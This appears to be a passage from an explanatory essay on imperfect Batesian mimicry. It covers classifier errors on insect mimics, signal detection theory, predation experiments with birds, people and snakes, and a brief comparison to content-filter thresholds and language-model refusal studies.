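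Neither classifier was trained on mimics, so the errors do not show that networks cannot learn the difference. Bhuiyan and colleagues trained another network to sort all 12 groups, and when they plotted its internal measurements, the groups formed 12 clean clusters. But the plot used the same 360 photographs as the training, and a network can memorise that many.

Better evidence comes from *Heliconius* butterflies, many of which mimic one another. In *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model* (2019), a network trained on 1,500 photographs identified the subspecies in 86 per cent of new photographs, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. That average includes subspecies that look nothing alike, so it does not measure accuracy on the most similar pairs. The result still suggests that the bee classifier's trouble came largely from its training.

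Classifiers can also mistake real bees for their mimics. For *Successes and limitations of pretrained YOLO detectors applied to unseen time-lapse images* (2025), Ștefan, Stark and colleagues set up smartphones above flowers in and around two German cities and ran a detector on the images. The detector had been trained mostly on volunteers' photographs of flower-visiting insects, including flies, some of which were probably hoverflies. Of 1,013 bees and wasps, it labelled 86 as flies. Half of those were honey bees and 23 were red-tailed bumble bees, both of which hoverflies mimic.

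The honey bees that the detector misclassified as flies were as large and sharp in the image as the ones it classified correctly, and its confidence scores were just as high, so poor images alone don't explain the errors. When it misclassified a honey bee, it chose "fly" 43 times out of 46, compared with 16 out of 24 for bees and wasps that hoverflies do not mimic. Ștefan and colleagues think mimicry is the most likely reason. They also considered whether the detector mainly mistakes bees for flies rather than the reverse, but only six hoverflies were misclassified in the other direction, too few to tell. The overall rates were similar, with 8.5 per cent of bees and wasps labelled as flies and 7.6 per cent of flies labelled as bees or wasps.

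More recent systems can answer questions about a photograph in words, but tests of them have not focused on mimics. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such systems, all with freely downloadable weights. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent for an organism's phylum, such as arthropods, to 12 per cent for its scientific name. The best system named 27 per cent of species correctly, about half the score of BioCLIP-2, a network specialised in identifying organisms.

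One part of this benchmark comes closer to the problem of look-alikes. The systems saw two photographs of animals such as leopards and had to answer whether both showed the same individual. In the hard version, the researchers paired photographs of different animals that looked alike, and photographs of the same animal that looked different, so that only the individual's markings gave the right answer. Seventeen of the 18 systems scored below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because they judged by general appearance, which the researchers had made misleading.

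*TerraIncognita* (2025) describes a system that assigned a moth to the genus *Ponometia* partly because the moth resembled a bird dropping. An expert judged that the photograph was not enough to identify the genus and rejected the species name the system went on to give. The example comes from a review of about 20 pictures, chosen because the system had given a more exact name than the expert would, so it does not show how often this happens.

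### Moths with owl eyes

*Automeris* moths cover their hindwings at rest. When disturbed, they suddenly reveal two large ringed spots that look to us like an owl's eyes. Small birds eat these moths and owls eat small birds, so the spots may frighten a bird by resembling its predator. Alternatively, any large, contrasting mark might startle the bird, and the likeness to an eye would be a coincidence.

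Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, argue that the moths' eyespots mimic owls. They cropped iNaturalist photographs to moth wings and owl faces and trained small networks to tell the two apart. They trained each of six designs ten times, using 4, 16 or 32 pattern detectors, with or without an extra layer of four units. The most complex networks labelled 60 per cent of the *Automeris* pictures as owls, and the mean error rate was 58 per cent. For comparison, networks separating owls from the imperial moth, which has no eyespots, had a median accuracy of 87.5 per cent.

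These numbers are weaker evidence of mimicry than they seem. Unlike the bee classifier, the networks were trained on correctly labelled images of the mimic. With two classes, random guessing gives an error rate of about 50 per cent, so even a perfect resemblance shouldn't produce 58. The coefficients that Skojec and colleagues published imply that, when trained without imperial moths, the six designs labelled between 51 and 60 per cent of the moths as owls. The design with 32 detectors and no extra layer produced the 60 per cent, and adding the layer reduced it to 51. The networks seem to have failed to learn the task, rather than learning what an owl looks like and then finding that likeness on a moth.

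The results with imperial moths show that networks of this kind can learn an easier version of the task. But imperial moths differ from *Automeris* in many other ways besides lacking eyespots, including colour. Isolating the effect of the eyespots would require *Automeris* photographs in which bars of equal size and contrast replaced them. It would also help to repeat the test with a larger network that had already learned general visual features, as VGG16 had.

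Skojec and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Theirs traced the network's uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy:

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

*p* is the network's output, from 0 for certainly a moth to 1 for certainly an owl. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. The maps mark the regions that contribute most to a high *H*. These were the rings and pale central glint of the moth's eyespot, and the owl's eye and the rings around it.

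This makes it less likely that an irrelevant part of the photograph caused the confusion. It does not distinguish the two explanations, though, because the eyespot is also the most conspicuous thing on the wing. A small network that responds to edges and contrast would probably react to it whether or not it resembled an eye.

A third result, from Skojec and colleagues, is that moth and owl species whose ranges overlapped more were more alike, as measured by another network. This is harder to explain by conspicuousness alone, because a mark can be striking without resembling the local owls. But the correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, though it was stronger after they excluded pairs that never meet. The very small p-value also probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the same species appear in many pairs.

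### Experiments with birds

Experiments with birds can directly separate the effect of looking like eyes from the effect of being conspicuous. In *Conspicuousness, not eye mimicry, makes "eyespots" effective antipredator signals* (2008), Stevens, Hardman and Stubbins put out artificial prey with different markings for wild birds to find. Prey with larger and more numerous spots survived better, but circles protected no better than bars, and arranging the spots to look more like eyes made no difference. Skojec and colleagues describe related experiments by Stevens in which survival depended mainly on the contrast of the marking.

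Other experiments suggest the opposite. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms* (Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which great tits watched animated butterflies. A pair of realistic eyespots deterred the birds as much as real owl eyes did, and more than equally contrasting marks that looked less like eyes.

Mizuno and colleagues combined 33 studies and favoured conspicuousness as the explanation. Compared with unmarked prey, eyespots increased avoidance by 24 per cent and other markings by 17 per cent, with no clear difference between the two. But 71 per cent of the results for other markings came from circles, so much of the comparison was between more and less eye-like circles, which makes a difference hard to detect. Larger marks worked better, as Stevens and colleagues had found, but more numerous marks tended to work worse, contrary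 to their result.

The dispute is unresolved, and both explanations could be true for different moths or different predators. Mizuno and colleagues noted that nobody had examined how closely the eyespots on butterfly wings resemble the eyes of birds of prey. Skojec and colleagues have begun to measure the resemblance, but measuring it does not show whether it is what frightens birds.

### From a mimic to a network's shortcut

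When a network misclassifies a mimic, the error shows that the network's rule is incomplete, but not which feature caused the mistake. A robber fly resembles a bumble bee in colour, fur and outline, and the error could come from any one of these or only from the combination. Many of the tachinids that mimic nothing were also labelled as bees, so a mimic's misclassification may not be due to its mimicry.

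Mimics are still useful as a first test because nobody designed them with the network in mind. They are realistic hard cases, and they retain features that a better rule could use, such as a fly's having two wings rather than a bee's four. To find the shortcut behind an error, a researcher would change one feature at a time, as Taylor and colleagues did when they tested chicks with printed insects. Removing colour is one such change, and it was more informative than the activation maps because it altered the network's answers.

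### From a network's error to a bird's

Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, went furthest in using a network as a stand-in for an animal. To test whether a bird could evolve a pattern that makes it look bigger to a rival, they trained a network to estimate the size of simulated birds in natural scenes. They then repeatedly altered the birds' colours, pixel by pixel, to raise the estimate. The birds developed stronger edges, dimmer centres and colours absent from the training pictures. A pattern developed against one network usually fooled four others trained separately.

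This makes it plausible that a body pattern could exploit a whole population of receivers whose brains differ slightly. But the researchers used the network's internal numbers to calculate each change. Designers of adversarial patches do this too, but evolution cannot. The network also stayed fixed as the patterns changed. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that the bright colours of guppies may work partly this way, but they did not test their patterns on animals.

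Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that the features their networks learned may have had little or no importance in the insects' evolution. Skojec and colleagues call their results indirect measures of visual similarity and say that a network is not comparable to a predator's decision-making. These caveats matter because neither team fitted its networks to any animal's behaviour, whereas Bain and colleagues had at least fitted their model to the pecking of pigeons.

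Birds would probably do better than the bee classifier, partly because a cropped close-up gives little idea of an insect's actual size, which the chicks seemed to use. A close-up also leaves out movement, although movement could help the mimic here, since the robber flies also buzz and fly like bees. Viewing angle matters too. In *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, people stood in for predators, and some hoverflies were easier to confuse with their model species from certain angles. The participants correctly identified 81 per cent of the insects in the bee group, which included hoverflies and real bees. Their test was different from the classifier's, but the result suggests that photographs often contain enough information to tell hoverflies from bees.

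Taylor and colleagues note that birds in the few earlier tests with real insects or pictures of them consistently distinguished wasps from every hoverfly, as their own great tits did. That evidence concerns wasp mimics, and nobody has shown the bee classifier's photographs to birds. A direct comparison would give birds and the classifier the same insects and check whether they make the same mistakes. *Seeing Through the Mimicry of Papilio bootes* takes a step in this direction by combining an image-similarity analysis of a swallowtail butterfly and its model species with a survey of how well people can tell them apart, although people are also only stand-ins for birds.

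Even a network with a bird's eyesight and experience might respond differently from a bird, because the bee classifier's training gave equal weight to its two errors. Its penalty was −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the correct class, so a probability of 0.1 for the right answer brought the same penalty whether the insect was a bee or a fly. A bird risks being stung if it mistakes a bee for a fly, but only misses a meal if it makes the opposite error.

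## Stings and electric shocks: how costly errors protect poor mimics

If a sting is much worse than a missed meal, a bird does best to avoid some banded insects even when they are probably hoverflies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives the point at which the bird should attack instead. Oaten, Pearce and Smyth (1975) applied it to this problem in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*.

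### The threshold rule

Suppose the bird judges each insect by one quantity, *x*, which measures how unlike a wasp the insect looks. Wasps vary, and so does the bird's view of them, so their values of *x* form a bell curve centred on 0. The mimics' values form an equally wide bell curve centred on *d*. Both *x* and *d* are measured in standard deviations, so the two curves overlap heavily at *d* = 1 and only a little at *d* = 3.

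Let *b* be what the bird gains by attacking a mimic instead of leaving it, and *c* what it loses by attacking a wasp instead of leaving it. Attacking pays when

P(mimic | *x*) × *b* > P(wasp | *x*) × *c*

If a sting harms a bird as much as a meal benefits it, the bird should attack any insect that is more likely to be a mimic than a wasp. If a sting is ten times as harmful, the bird should attack only when the chance that the insect is a mimic is above ten in eleven, or 91 per cent.

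That chance depends on how common each insect is and on how typical *x* is of each. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the condition becomes

(height of the mimic curve at *x*) / (height of the wasp curve at *x*) > *B*

where *B* = (*c* × number of wasps) / (*b* × number of mimics). For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the left-hand side is *dx* − *d*²/2. This rises steadily with *x*, so there is a single value above which attacking pays:

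threshold = *d*/2 + ln(*B*)/*d*

When *B* is 1, the threshold lies midway between the typical wasp and the typical mimic. As wasps become more painful or more numerous, the threshold moves towards the mimics and then past them.

If *d* = 1, *c* = *b* and there are three wasps for every mimic, *B* is 3 and the threshold is 1.6, so the bird attacks about 27 per cent of the mimics and 5.5 per cent of the wasps. If *c* rises to 10*b* while the insects' appearance and the bird's eyesight stay the same, *B* is 30 and the threshold is 3.9, so the bird attacks about 0.2 per cent of the mimics and 0.005 per cent of the wasps.

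If a mimic is perfect (*d* = 0), the bird cannot distinguish it from its model by appearance, so it should avoid every banded insect if *B* is above 1 and attack every one if *B* is below 1. Kikuchi and Pfennig, citing Oaten and colleagues, note that even a perfect disguise is useless if the model species is rare or harmless enough.

### Why selection for a closer likeness fades

The same calculation shows how good a disguise has to be. The table still assumes three wasps per mimic, and that the bird uses the best threshold for each distance.

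| Distance *d* between mimic and wasp | Share of mimics the bird attacks if *c* = *b* | Share of mimics the bird attacks if *c* = 10*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 24% |
| 3 | 87% | 64% |

Mimics at distance 2 from a painful wasp are slightly safer than mimics at distance 1 from a mild one.

Natural selection acts on differences between individual flies, though, and all of them face the threshold the birds already have. Suppose one fly in the *d* = 1 population looks 0.1 closer to the wasp than its neighbours do. If the wasp's sting is mild, the fly's chance of attack at each encounter falls from 27.5 to 24.2 per cent. If the sting is painful, it falls from 0.19 to 0.13 per cent. The benefit is about sixty times smaller when the sting is painful, so selection for a closer likeness is far weaker, which biologists call relaxed selection.

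Sherratt (2002), in a paper also called *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, reached this conclusion with a similar calculation. He found little or no selection for closer resemblance beyond a certain point if the model species is harmful to attack, or if the mimic is rare or of little benefit to the predator, for instance because it is hard to catch.

Some evidence supports the part about the mimic's worth. Kikuchi and Pfennig cite a comparison of hoverfly species in which the larger ones, which make bigger meals, tended to be better mimics. In *The Effect of Alternative Prey*, Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004) found in an experiment with birds that imperfect mimics died out when other prey were scarce, but that plentiful alternatives relaxed the selection against them. A bird surrounded by safe food loses little by leaving an insect it is unsure about, so *b* is small.

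Sherratt's calculation also implies, oddly, that a mimic dividing its time equally between places with two different model species does best with a compromise that looks more like the less harmful one. The table suggests that this is because a vague likeness is enough near a painful wasp, but the mimic needs a close one near a mild wasp.

Gilbert objects that selection for a better likeness never quite disappears, so it should eventually produce perfect mimics. In the example with the painful wasp, the better-disguised fly avoids about one attack in every 2,000 encounters, and in a large population even that could matter over many generations. Poor mimics will therefore stay poor only if something opposes this selection. Gilbert's suggested possibilities include the resources needed to produce the colours and the presence of several model species. The opposing force need not be strong, though,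 when mistakes badly hurt the predator.

### Thirty people with wristbands

The most direct test of whether harsher penalties for mistakes protect poor mimics used people as the predators. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, recruited 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln to play a computer game. Players saw rectangles of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose to attack or skip each one. In rectangles representing the model species, each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being blue. For the mimics, this chance varied from 20 to 80 per cent, so some were nearly perfect and others were plainly too blue or too yellow. Players gained a point for attacking a mimic, lost one for attacking the model species, and kept the same score if they skipped.

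Attacking the model species also triggered the player's wristband. Players were randomly assigned wristbands that either gave an electric shock, about as unpleasant as the static from a car door, or only vibrated. They studied 36 labelled examples of each kind of rectangle for as long as they liked and then judged 30 new ones.

The mimics that players skipped were poorer under the threat of a shock than under the threat of a vibration. Their share of blue pixels was 5.6 percentage points further from 50 per cent in the shock group than in the vibration group (standard error 0.8), a sizeable shift on a scale that ran to about 30 points. The effect of likeness on skipping also differed between the groups (P = 0.016).

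Players facing a shock also took longer to attack, especially when the rectangle looked much like the model species. When they skipped, they were about as quick as the other group.

Pike and Burman expected the shock to protect the model species too, which would have confirmed that the penalty worked as intended, but the evidence for this was weak. Players skipped the model species 93.3 per cent of the time overall. The odds of skipping it were 1.57 times as high under shock, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 3.03 (P = 0.168). Pike and Burman conclude that the two groups were equally good at recognising it. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion because it includes a threefold increase in the odds, and players made so few mistakes with the model species that there was little room for improvement. The threshold rule predicts fewer attacks on both mimics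 and model species, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts it.

Skipping a rectangle in the game also gave no feedback, so players who skipped more for fear of the shock learned less about which ones were safe. *The perfection of mimicry* (2017) treats such ignorance as a more fundamental explanation of imperfect mimicry than overlap in appearance. A predator that is still learning may stop trying imperfect mimics and so never find out that they are harmless. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give wary predators more labelled examples and leave the penalty unchanged. If the predators then attacked more mimics, they had been short of information. Pike and Burman's players did have some information, because they had seen 36 labelled mimics before they began.

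### Weaker results from birds and salamanders

In animals, the effect of an error's severity is harder to find. Pike and Burman describe a 1977 experiment in which Goodale and Sneddon offered wild birds artificial prey that resembled a distasteful model to varying degrees. Birds with experience of a highly distasteful model rejected poorer mimics than did birds with experience of a mildly distasteful one, as the rule predicts. But the birds saw the prey side by side, whereas in nature they would usually meet them one after another.

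Lindström, Alatalo and Mappes tested this in 1997 with great tits and two strengths of bitter chloroquine. The more bitter model species survived better. Its mimics did somewhat better too, but Pike and Burman point out that the difference was not statistically significant. Gilbert reads the experiment more favourably, writing that when the model species was very distasteful, the birds "clearly did not bother to discriminate" and poor mimics gained.

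Kikuchi and Pfennig also count the experiment as support for relaxed selection, which they judged the best supported of the 11 explanations for imperfect mimicry they reviewed. Much of that support, however, comes from changes in the number of mimics or in their value to the predator. Their evidence on the harm from attacking the model species was these same two bird experiments.

Kraemer, Serb and Adams (2015), in *Model toxin level does not directly influence the evolution of mimicry*, looked for the effect in the wild. The model species was a newt, *Notophthalmus viridescens*, whose orange-red young carry the nerve poison tetrodotoxin in their skin. The mimic was a red form of a harmless salamander, *Plethodon cinereus*. They collected 318 newts and 123 mimics from 32 sites in western Massachusetts, measured the newts' poison, and calculated how different the two animals' colours would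 look to a bird.

The newts' poison varied widely, from undetectable in some places to over a milligram per gram of skin in others. If the harm a predator suffers by mistakenly attacking a poisonous newt relaxes selection on the mimics, they should match the newts less closely where the newts are more poisonous. Kraemer and colleagues found no such relationship, and the mimics were no more common in those places either.

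This counts against a strong effect, but they could have missed a weak one, because they found mimics at only 14 of the 32 places. It is also not known how much of the poison it takes to affect a bird, so the differences between places may not have mattered to the predators. The threshold rule predicts modest effects from modest differences in cost, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost, *c*. Doubling *c* moves the threshold by 0.69/*d*, whatever the starting value of *c*.

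Pike and Burman suspect that the penalties in earlier experiments were too mild. Birds will put up with some bitter food, while a wasp sting can hurt badly and interfere with feeding. They may be right, but the clearest evidence that the severity of the penalty matters still comes from a game played by people.

### Time as a cost

Telling a fly from a wasp takes time, even when there is no risk of a sting. Chittka and Osorio explain that animals with noisy senses have to collect evidence until they have enough to decide. Bees, mice and people generally tell similar things apart better when they take longer. In the threshold rule, a longer look increases *d*. If a bird averages four independent glimpses of an insect, the noise halves, and *d* rises from 1 to 2.

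The value of looking closely depends on the sting. With three wasps per mimic and *c* = *b*, raising *d* from 1 to 2 increases the bird's average gain by about a tenth of a meal for each insect it meets. With *c* = 10*b*, the increase is only about a thirtieth of a meal, because the bird will leave most of the insects anyway. A painful wasp therefore makes a bird more cautious and gives it less reason to look closely. If the feeding time lost to extra glimpses is worth more than a thirtieth of a meal, the bird should leave anything banded and search elsewhere.

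Chittka and Osorio call this a "safety first" policy and propose a test with three kinds of prey. Red prey taste bad, red-orange prey look similar but are good to eat, and blue prey are good to eat and easy to tell from the red. A bird with plenty of time should take both the red-orange and the blue. A bird in a hurry should take only the blue, even though this halves its food intake.

Some predators hesitate long enough for a poor mimic to escape. Kuchta, Krakauer and Sinervo (2008), in *Why Does the Yellow-Eyed Ensatina Have Yellow Eyes?*, showed jays a poisonous newt and then a harmless salamander. The jays took a median of 315 seconds to touch a subspecies that resembles the newt, compared with 52 seconds for a subspecies without the warning colours. The delay could reflect fear as much as careful inspection, but either way it gives the salamander over four extra minutes.

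### A bad threshold or bad features

A poor mimic can therefore deceive a receiver that can tell it from the model species, even one as discerning as the great tits that Taylor and colleagues trained. Lynn (2005) notes in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* that inexperience, as well as poor eyesight, can make the two bell curves overlap.

Machine classifiers can fail in the same way. A classifier that scores its inputs has a cut-off, also called the operating point, which corresponds to the bird's threshold. Suppose the developers of a content filter care most about not blocking ordinary customers. They will set a high cut-off for blocking, and clumsily disguised attacks may get through even though the filter scores them as more suspicious than ordinary requests. The developers need to lower the cut-off rather than teach the filter new features, or accept the missed attacks in exchange for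 fewer wrongly blocked requests.

Developers cannot tell which kind of failure has occurred from the number of errors at one cut-off. They need the full error curve, usually called the ROC curve, which they plot by moving the cut-off through its whole range and recording two numbers at each setting. For the bird, these are the share of mimics it attacks and the share of wasps it attacks. The two birds in the worked example behave very differently, but both lie on the curve for *d* = 1. A bird that had learned nothing about the features that separate fly from wasp would lie on a lower curve, and changing its threshold would only move it along that curve.

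If the curve passes through an acceptable pair of error rates, the threshold is in the wrong place. If it does not, the classifier needs better features or better training. The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on the threshold, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes. For both birds the area is 0.76, which means a randomly chosen mimic has a 76% chance of looking less wasp-like than a randomly chosen wasp.

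A filter may separate undisguised attacks from ordinary requests almost perfectly and still fail against one particular disguise, so developers should plot the curve using disguised attacks and the requests they imitate. For the bee classifier in the previous section, a curve based on its scores for mimics and real bees would show whether losing colour had improved its ability to separate them or had only shifted its threshold.

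*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that had to decide whether a question called for a software tool. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on questions that need the tool and questions that do not, was almost the same (0.65 and 0.64). Yet one model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many that did not need it. Because the models separated the two kinds of question about equally well, the first should use the tool more often on this test and the second should use it less.

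Moving the threshold does not always help. In a larger test of 44 language models, Dong and colleagues found 12 that were poor at telling when a tool was warranted. Some answered yes in almost every case and others in almost none.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied the effect of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a user's request. They tested 13 language models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that merely look dangerous. To separate the two kinds of change, they used the formula

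*d* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* is the share of harmless ones refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations. Prompts that stressed refusing made all 13 readier to refuse than prompts that stressed answering, but prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d*. At a *d* of 2.4, which is typical of their results, the average shift corresponds to refusing 82 instead of 74 per cent of harmful requests, and 7 instead of 4 per cent of harmless ones. The result rests mainly on ten of the language models, because the three most advanced ones each faced only 28 to 30 requests.

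The formula needs only one cut-off, but it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three language models telling correct from incorrect answers to factual questions. If the widths were equal, a plot of z(*H*) against z(*F*) would have a slope of 1, but the slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, tightening the cut-off until false alarms fall from 10 to 1 per cent raises the calculated *d* by about 0.4, although the features have not changed. This effect could account for some of the small changes in *d* that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. Measuring *H* and *F* at many cut-offs avoids the problem, because it traces the curve without assuming its shape.

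## Butterflies and coral snakes: how protection changes when mimics become common

The best threshold also depends on how common the mimics are. The examples so far had three wasps for every mimic. Suppose the number of mimics grows while the number of wasps stays the same. A bird that attacks banded insects now gets a meal more often and a sting less often, so it does better if it also attacks insects that look more like wasps. The bird lowers its threshold and eats a larger share of the mimics, but it also attacks a larger share of the wasps, because the same threshold applies to both. Each additional mimic therefore makes the signal less protective for the other mimics and for the wasps. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, because a mimic does worse as its kind becomes more common.

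The table shows the size of the effect for *d* = 1, if the bird always uses the best threshold.

| What the bird meets | Mimics attacked if *c* = *b* | Wasps attacked if *c* = *b* | Mimics attacked if *c* = 10*b* | Wasps attacked if *c* = 10*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wasps per mimic | 27% | 5.5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Equal numbers | 69% | 31% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Three mimics per wasp | 95% | 73% | 24% | 4% |

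A painful sting delays the loss of protection but does not prevent it. If a sting is ten times as bad as a meal is good, mimics have to outnumber wasps ten to one before the bird attacks 69 per cent of them.

Frequency dependence can also keep a species from becoming entirely mimetic. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of why some species keep several forms, mimetic and non-mimetic forms can both persist if the mimics lose their advantage before they replace the non-mimics.

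The rule assumes that the bird knows the ratio of wasps to mimics. A real bird has to learn the ratio from what it has eaten, or inherit a level of caution that suited its ancestors, so its estimate may reflect an earlier time or a different place.

### Coral snakes and their imitators

Coral snakes are venomous relatives of cobras, with rings of red, black and yellow or white. In the south-eastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake has similar rings. It lives alongside the eastern coral snake in some places and far from any coral snake in others. Arizona has another such pair, the western coral snake and the Sonoran mountain kingsnake.

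David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig used both pairs in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2001. They put out about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, some inside the coral snakes' range and some outside it, according to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001). Each group of three had one snake ringed like a kingsnake, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. The striped snakes were included to test whether predators simply avoid bright colours. Several weeks later, Karin Pfennig checked the snakes for tooth marks from foxes, raccoons, bears and other carnivores, without knowing where each snake had been.

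If predators ignored the pattern, a third of their attacks would fall on the ringed replicas. In Arizona, the share was about 13 per cent inside the coral snake's range and about 50 per cent outside it, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. Outside the range in North Carolina, it was 65 per cent. The rings therefore seem to have protected the replicas where coral snakes lived and made them more vulnerable elsewhere, probably because bright rings are easy to see. Some of the Arizona sites were on one mountain, no more than about three miles apart, yet predators behaved differently at the higher sites, where there were no coral snakes.

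Most of this evidence compares places with coral snakes to places without them, although attacks on the ringed snakes also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rarer. The threshold rule also makes a prediction for places where the model species is present but rare. Suppose most mimics are at *d* = 1, a few poorer ones are at *d* = 2, and a mistake harms the predator ten times as much as a meal benefits it. With three coral snakes per mimic, a predator using the best threshold attacks 0.2 per cent of the good mimics and 3 per cent of the poor ones. With three mimics per coral snake, it attacks 24 per cent of the good mimics and 62 per cent of the poor ones. Both kinds lose protection, but the poor mimics lose far more, so selection for a close likeness should be strongest where the model species is rare.

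Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, compared scarlet kingsnakes, which mimic coral snakes, in Florida, where coral snakes are common, and in North Carolina, at the edge of the coral snakes' range. In museum collections and published records, the average county had 2.6 coral snakes per scarlet kingsnake in Florida and 0.4 in North Carolina. The North Carolina kingsnakes were the better mimics. Their proportions of red and black did not differ detectably from those of local coral snakes, whereas Florida kingsnakes differed in both colours and varied more from snake to snake.

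Harper and Pfennig then put out 300 replicas in each state, divided equally among good mimics, poor mimics with more red and less black, and plain brown snakes. In North Carolina, carnivores attacked 21 of them. On average, good mimics received 12.5 per cent of the attacks on each line of replicas, poor mimics 41 per cent and brown snakes 47 per cent. Only the figure for good mimics differed clearly from a third.

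The Florida half of the experiment is much weaker. Harper and Pfennig report that predators there attacked good and poor mimics equally often, as the theory predicts, but they recorded only nine attacks, along four of the ten lines. Good and poor mimics each received half of the attacks, which left none for the brown snakes. If coral snakes protect even their poor mimics in Florida, the brown snakes should have received most of the attacks. Nine attacks are too few to refute the theory, but they do not support it either. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) provide better support in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, where they found that predators attacked intermediate mimics more often only where coral snakes were rare.

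### One butterfly in two forests

*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison with birds. The model species was the butterfly *Adelpha iphiclus*, whose caterpillars eat plants that are probably toxic, and the mimic was *Adelpha serpa*, whose caterpillars mostly eat harmless ones. The two look almost the same to people, with a slight difference in the white on their wings. The researchers put out 500 paper replicas of each species, and 500 of an edible butterfly, *Junonia evarete*, at a reserve in Costa Rica, and the same numbers in Ecuador. Over four days, they counted beak marks in the replicas' plasticine bodies.

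| | Butterflies recorded, model species : mimic | Attacks on model species | Attacks on mimic | Attacks on edible butterfly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 36 : 22 | 30 | 56 | 52 |
| Ecuador | 84 : 1 | 10 | 9 | 17 |

In Ecuador, the mimic was as well protected as the model species, and in Costa Rica it was no better protected than an edible butterfly. This fits frequency dependence, but the model species in Costa Rica kept much of its protection. With a single threshold, a large number of mimics should have harmed both species. The birds seem to have learned to tell the two apart, which amounts to an increase in *d* as well as a change in the threshold. When mimics are common enough to be worth eating, birds have a reason to look closely and plenty of practice.

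There were only two forests, and they may also have differed in their birds or in the other food available. Nobody had measured how toxic the adult butterflies were. The Costa Rican ratio of 1.6 to 1 is an average over 18 months. In the three months before the experiment, observers recorded one adult of the model species and 12 mimics, so the birds may recently have encountered more mimics than models.

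That could help explain why protection failed in Costa Rica when mimics made up 38 per cent of the total, whereas Jane Brower's caged starlings still spared some mimics at 60 per cent, in a 1960 experiment that Finkbeiner and colleagues describe. There is no fixed percentage at which mimicry should fail. At *d* = 1 and 60 per cent mimics, a bird following the threshold rule attacks 82 per cent of the mimics if *c* = *b* but only 8 per cent if *c* = 10*b*.

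### How recent the experience has to be

If birds judge by recent encounters, a mimic should do best when it appears just after the model species, because birds would have learned to avoid the signal before any mimics could interfere with that learning. Robinson, Novick and colleagues (2025) expected this but found the opposite in *Is temporal synchrony necessary for effective Batesian mimicry?*

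The model species was the pipevine swallowtail, a toxic butterfly, and the mimic was *Limenitis arthemis astyanax*, an edible butterfly that resembles it imperfectly. The experiment took place in a Massachusetts reserve about 160 kilometres north of the swallowtail's usual range, so few of the birds there would have known it. The team used 7,500 clay-bodied replicas of these two species and the buckeye, an edible control, and painted the swallowtails' bodies with a bitter substance. On three transects, they put out swallowtails and buckeyes for four days, removed them, and put out mimics and fresh buckeyes one, two or four weeks after the start. On a fourth transect, they put out all three species together.

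Where all three butterflies were present, birds attacked 6 swallowtails, 4 mimics and 15 buckeyes. On the other transects, they attacked mimics at least as often as buckeyes, even where the mimics appeared only a few days after the swallowtails had gone. Robinson and colleagues suggest that birds rely more on current information than on what they learned earlier.

These numbers are small, and the effect of timing on protection was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (P = 0.076). Each timing also had its own transect, so a difference between the four stretches of forest could look like an effect of timing. The researchers found no sign that attacks clustered in space or that the mix of bird species changed during the experiment. These checks help, but they cannot replace running each timing on several transects.

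The transects also differed because, on those with a gap, birds had already pecked at clay buckeyes and found nothing to eat. Attacks on buckeyes declined during those first four days, and Robinson and colleagues could not rule out that the birds had learned to avoid both species. If so, the buckeye was no longer a neutral comparison, and the study could have missed some protection for the mimic.

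Other predators remember for longer. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026) offered 25 captive-bred wall lizards an unpalatable ant and its edible mimics. The lizards ate 1.9 times as many mimics without experience of the unpalatable ant as they did after it. Two months after that experience, they still chose the less accurate mimic first in 83 per cent of cases. The mimics also harmed the model species. Lizards ate 1.4 times as many of the unpalatable ants when these were closer to the mimics, as would be expected if eating a mimic makes a lizard more willing to attack the next similar ant.

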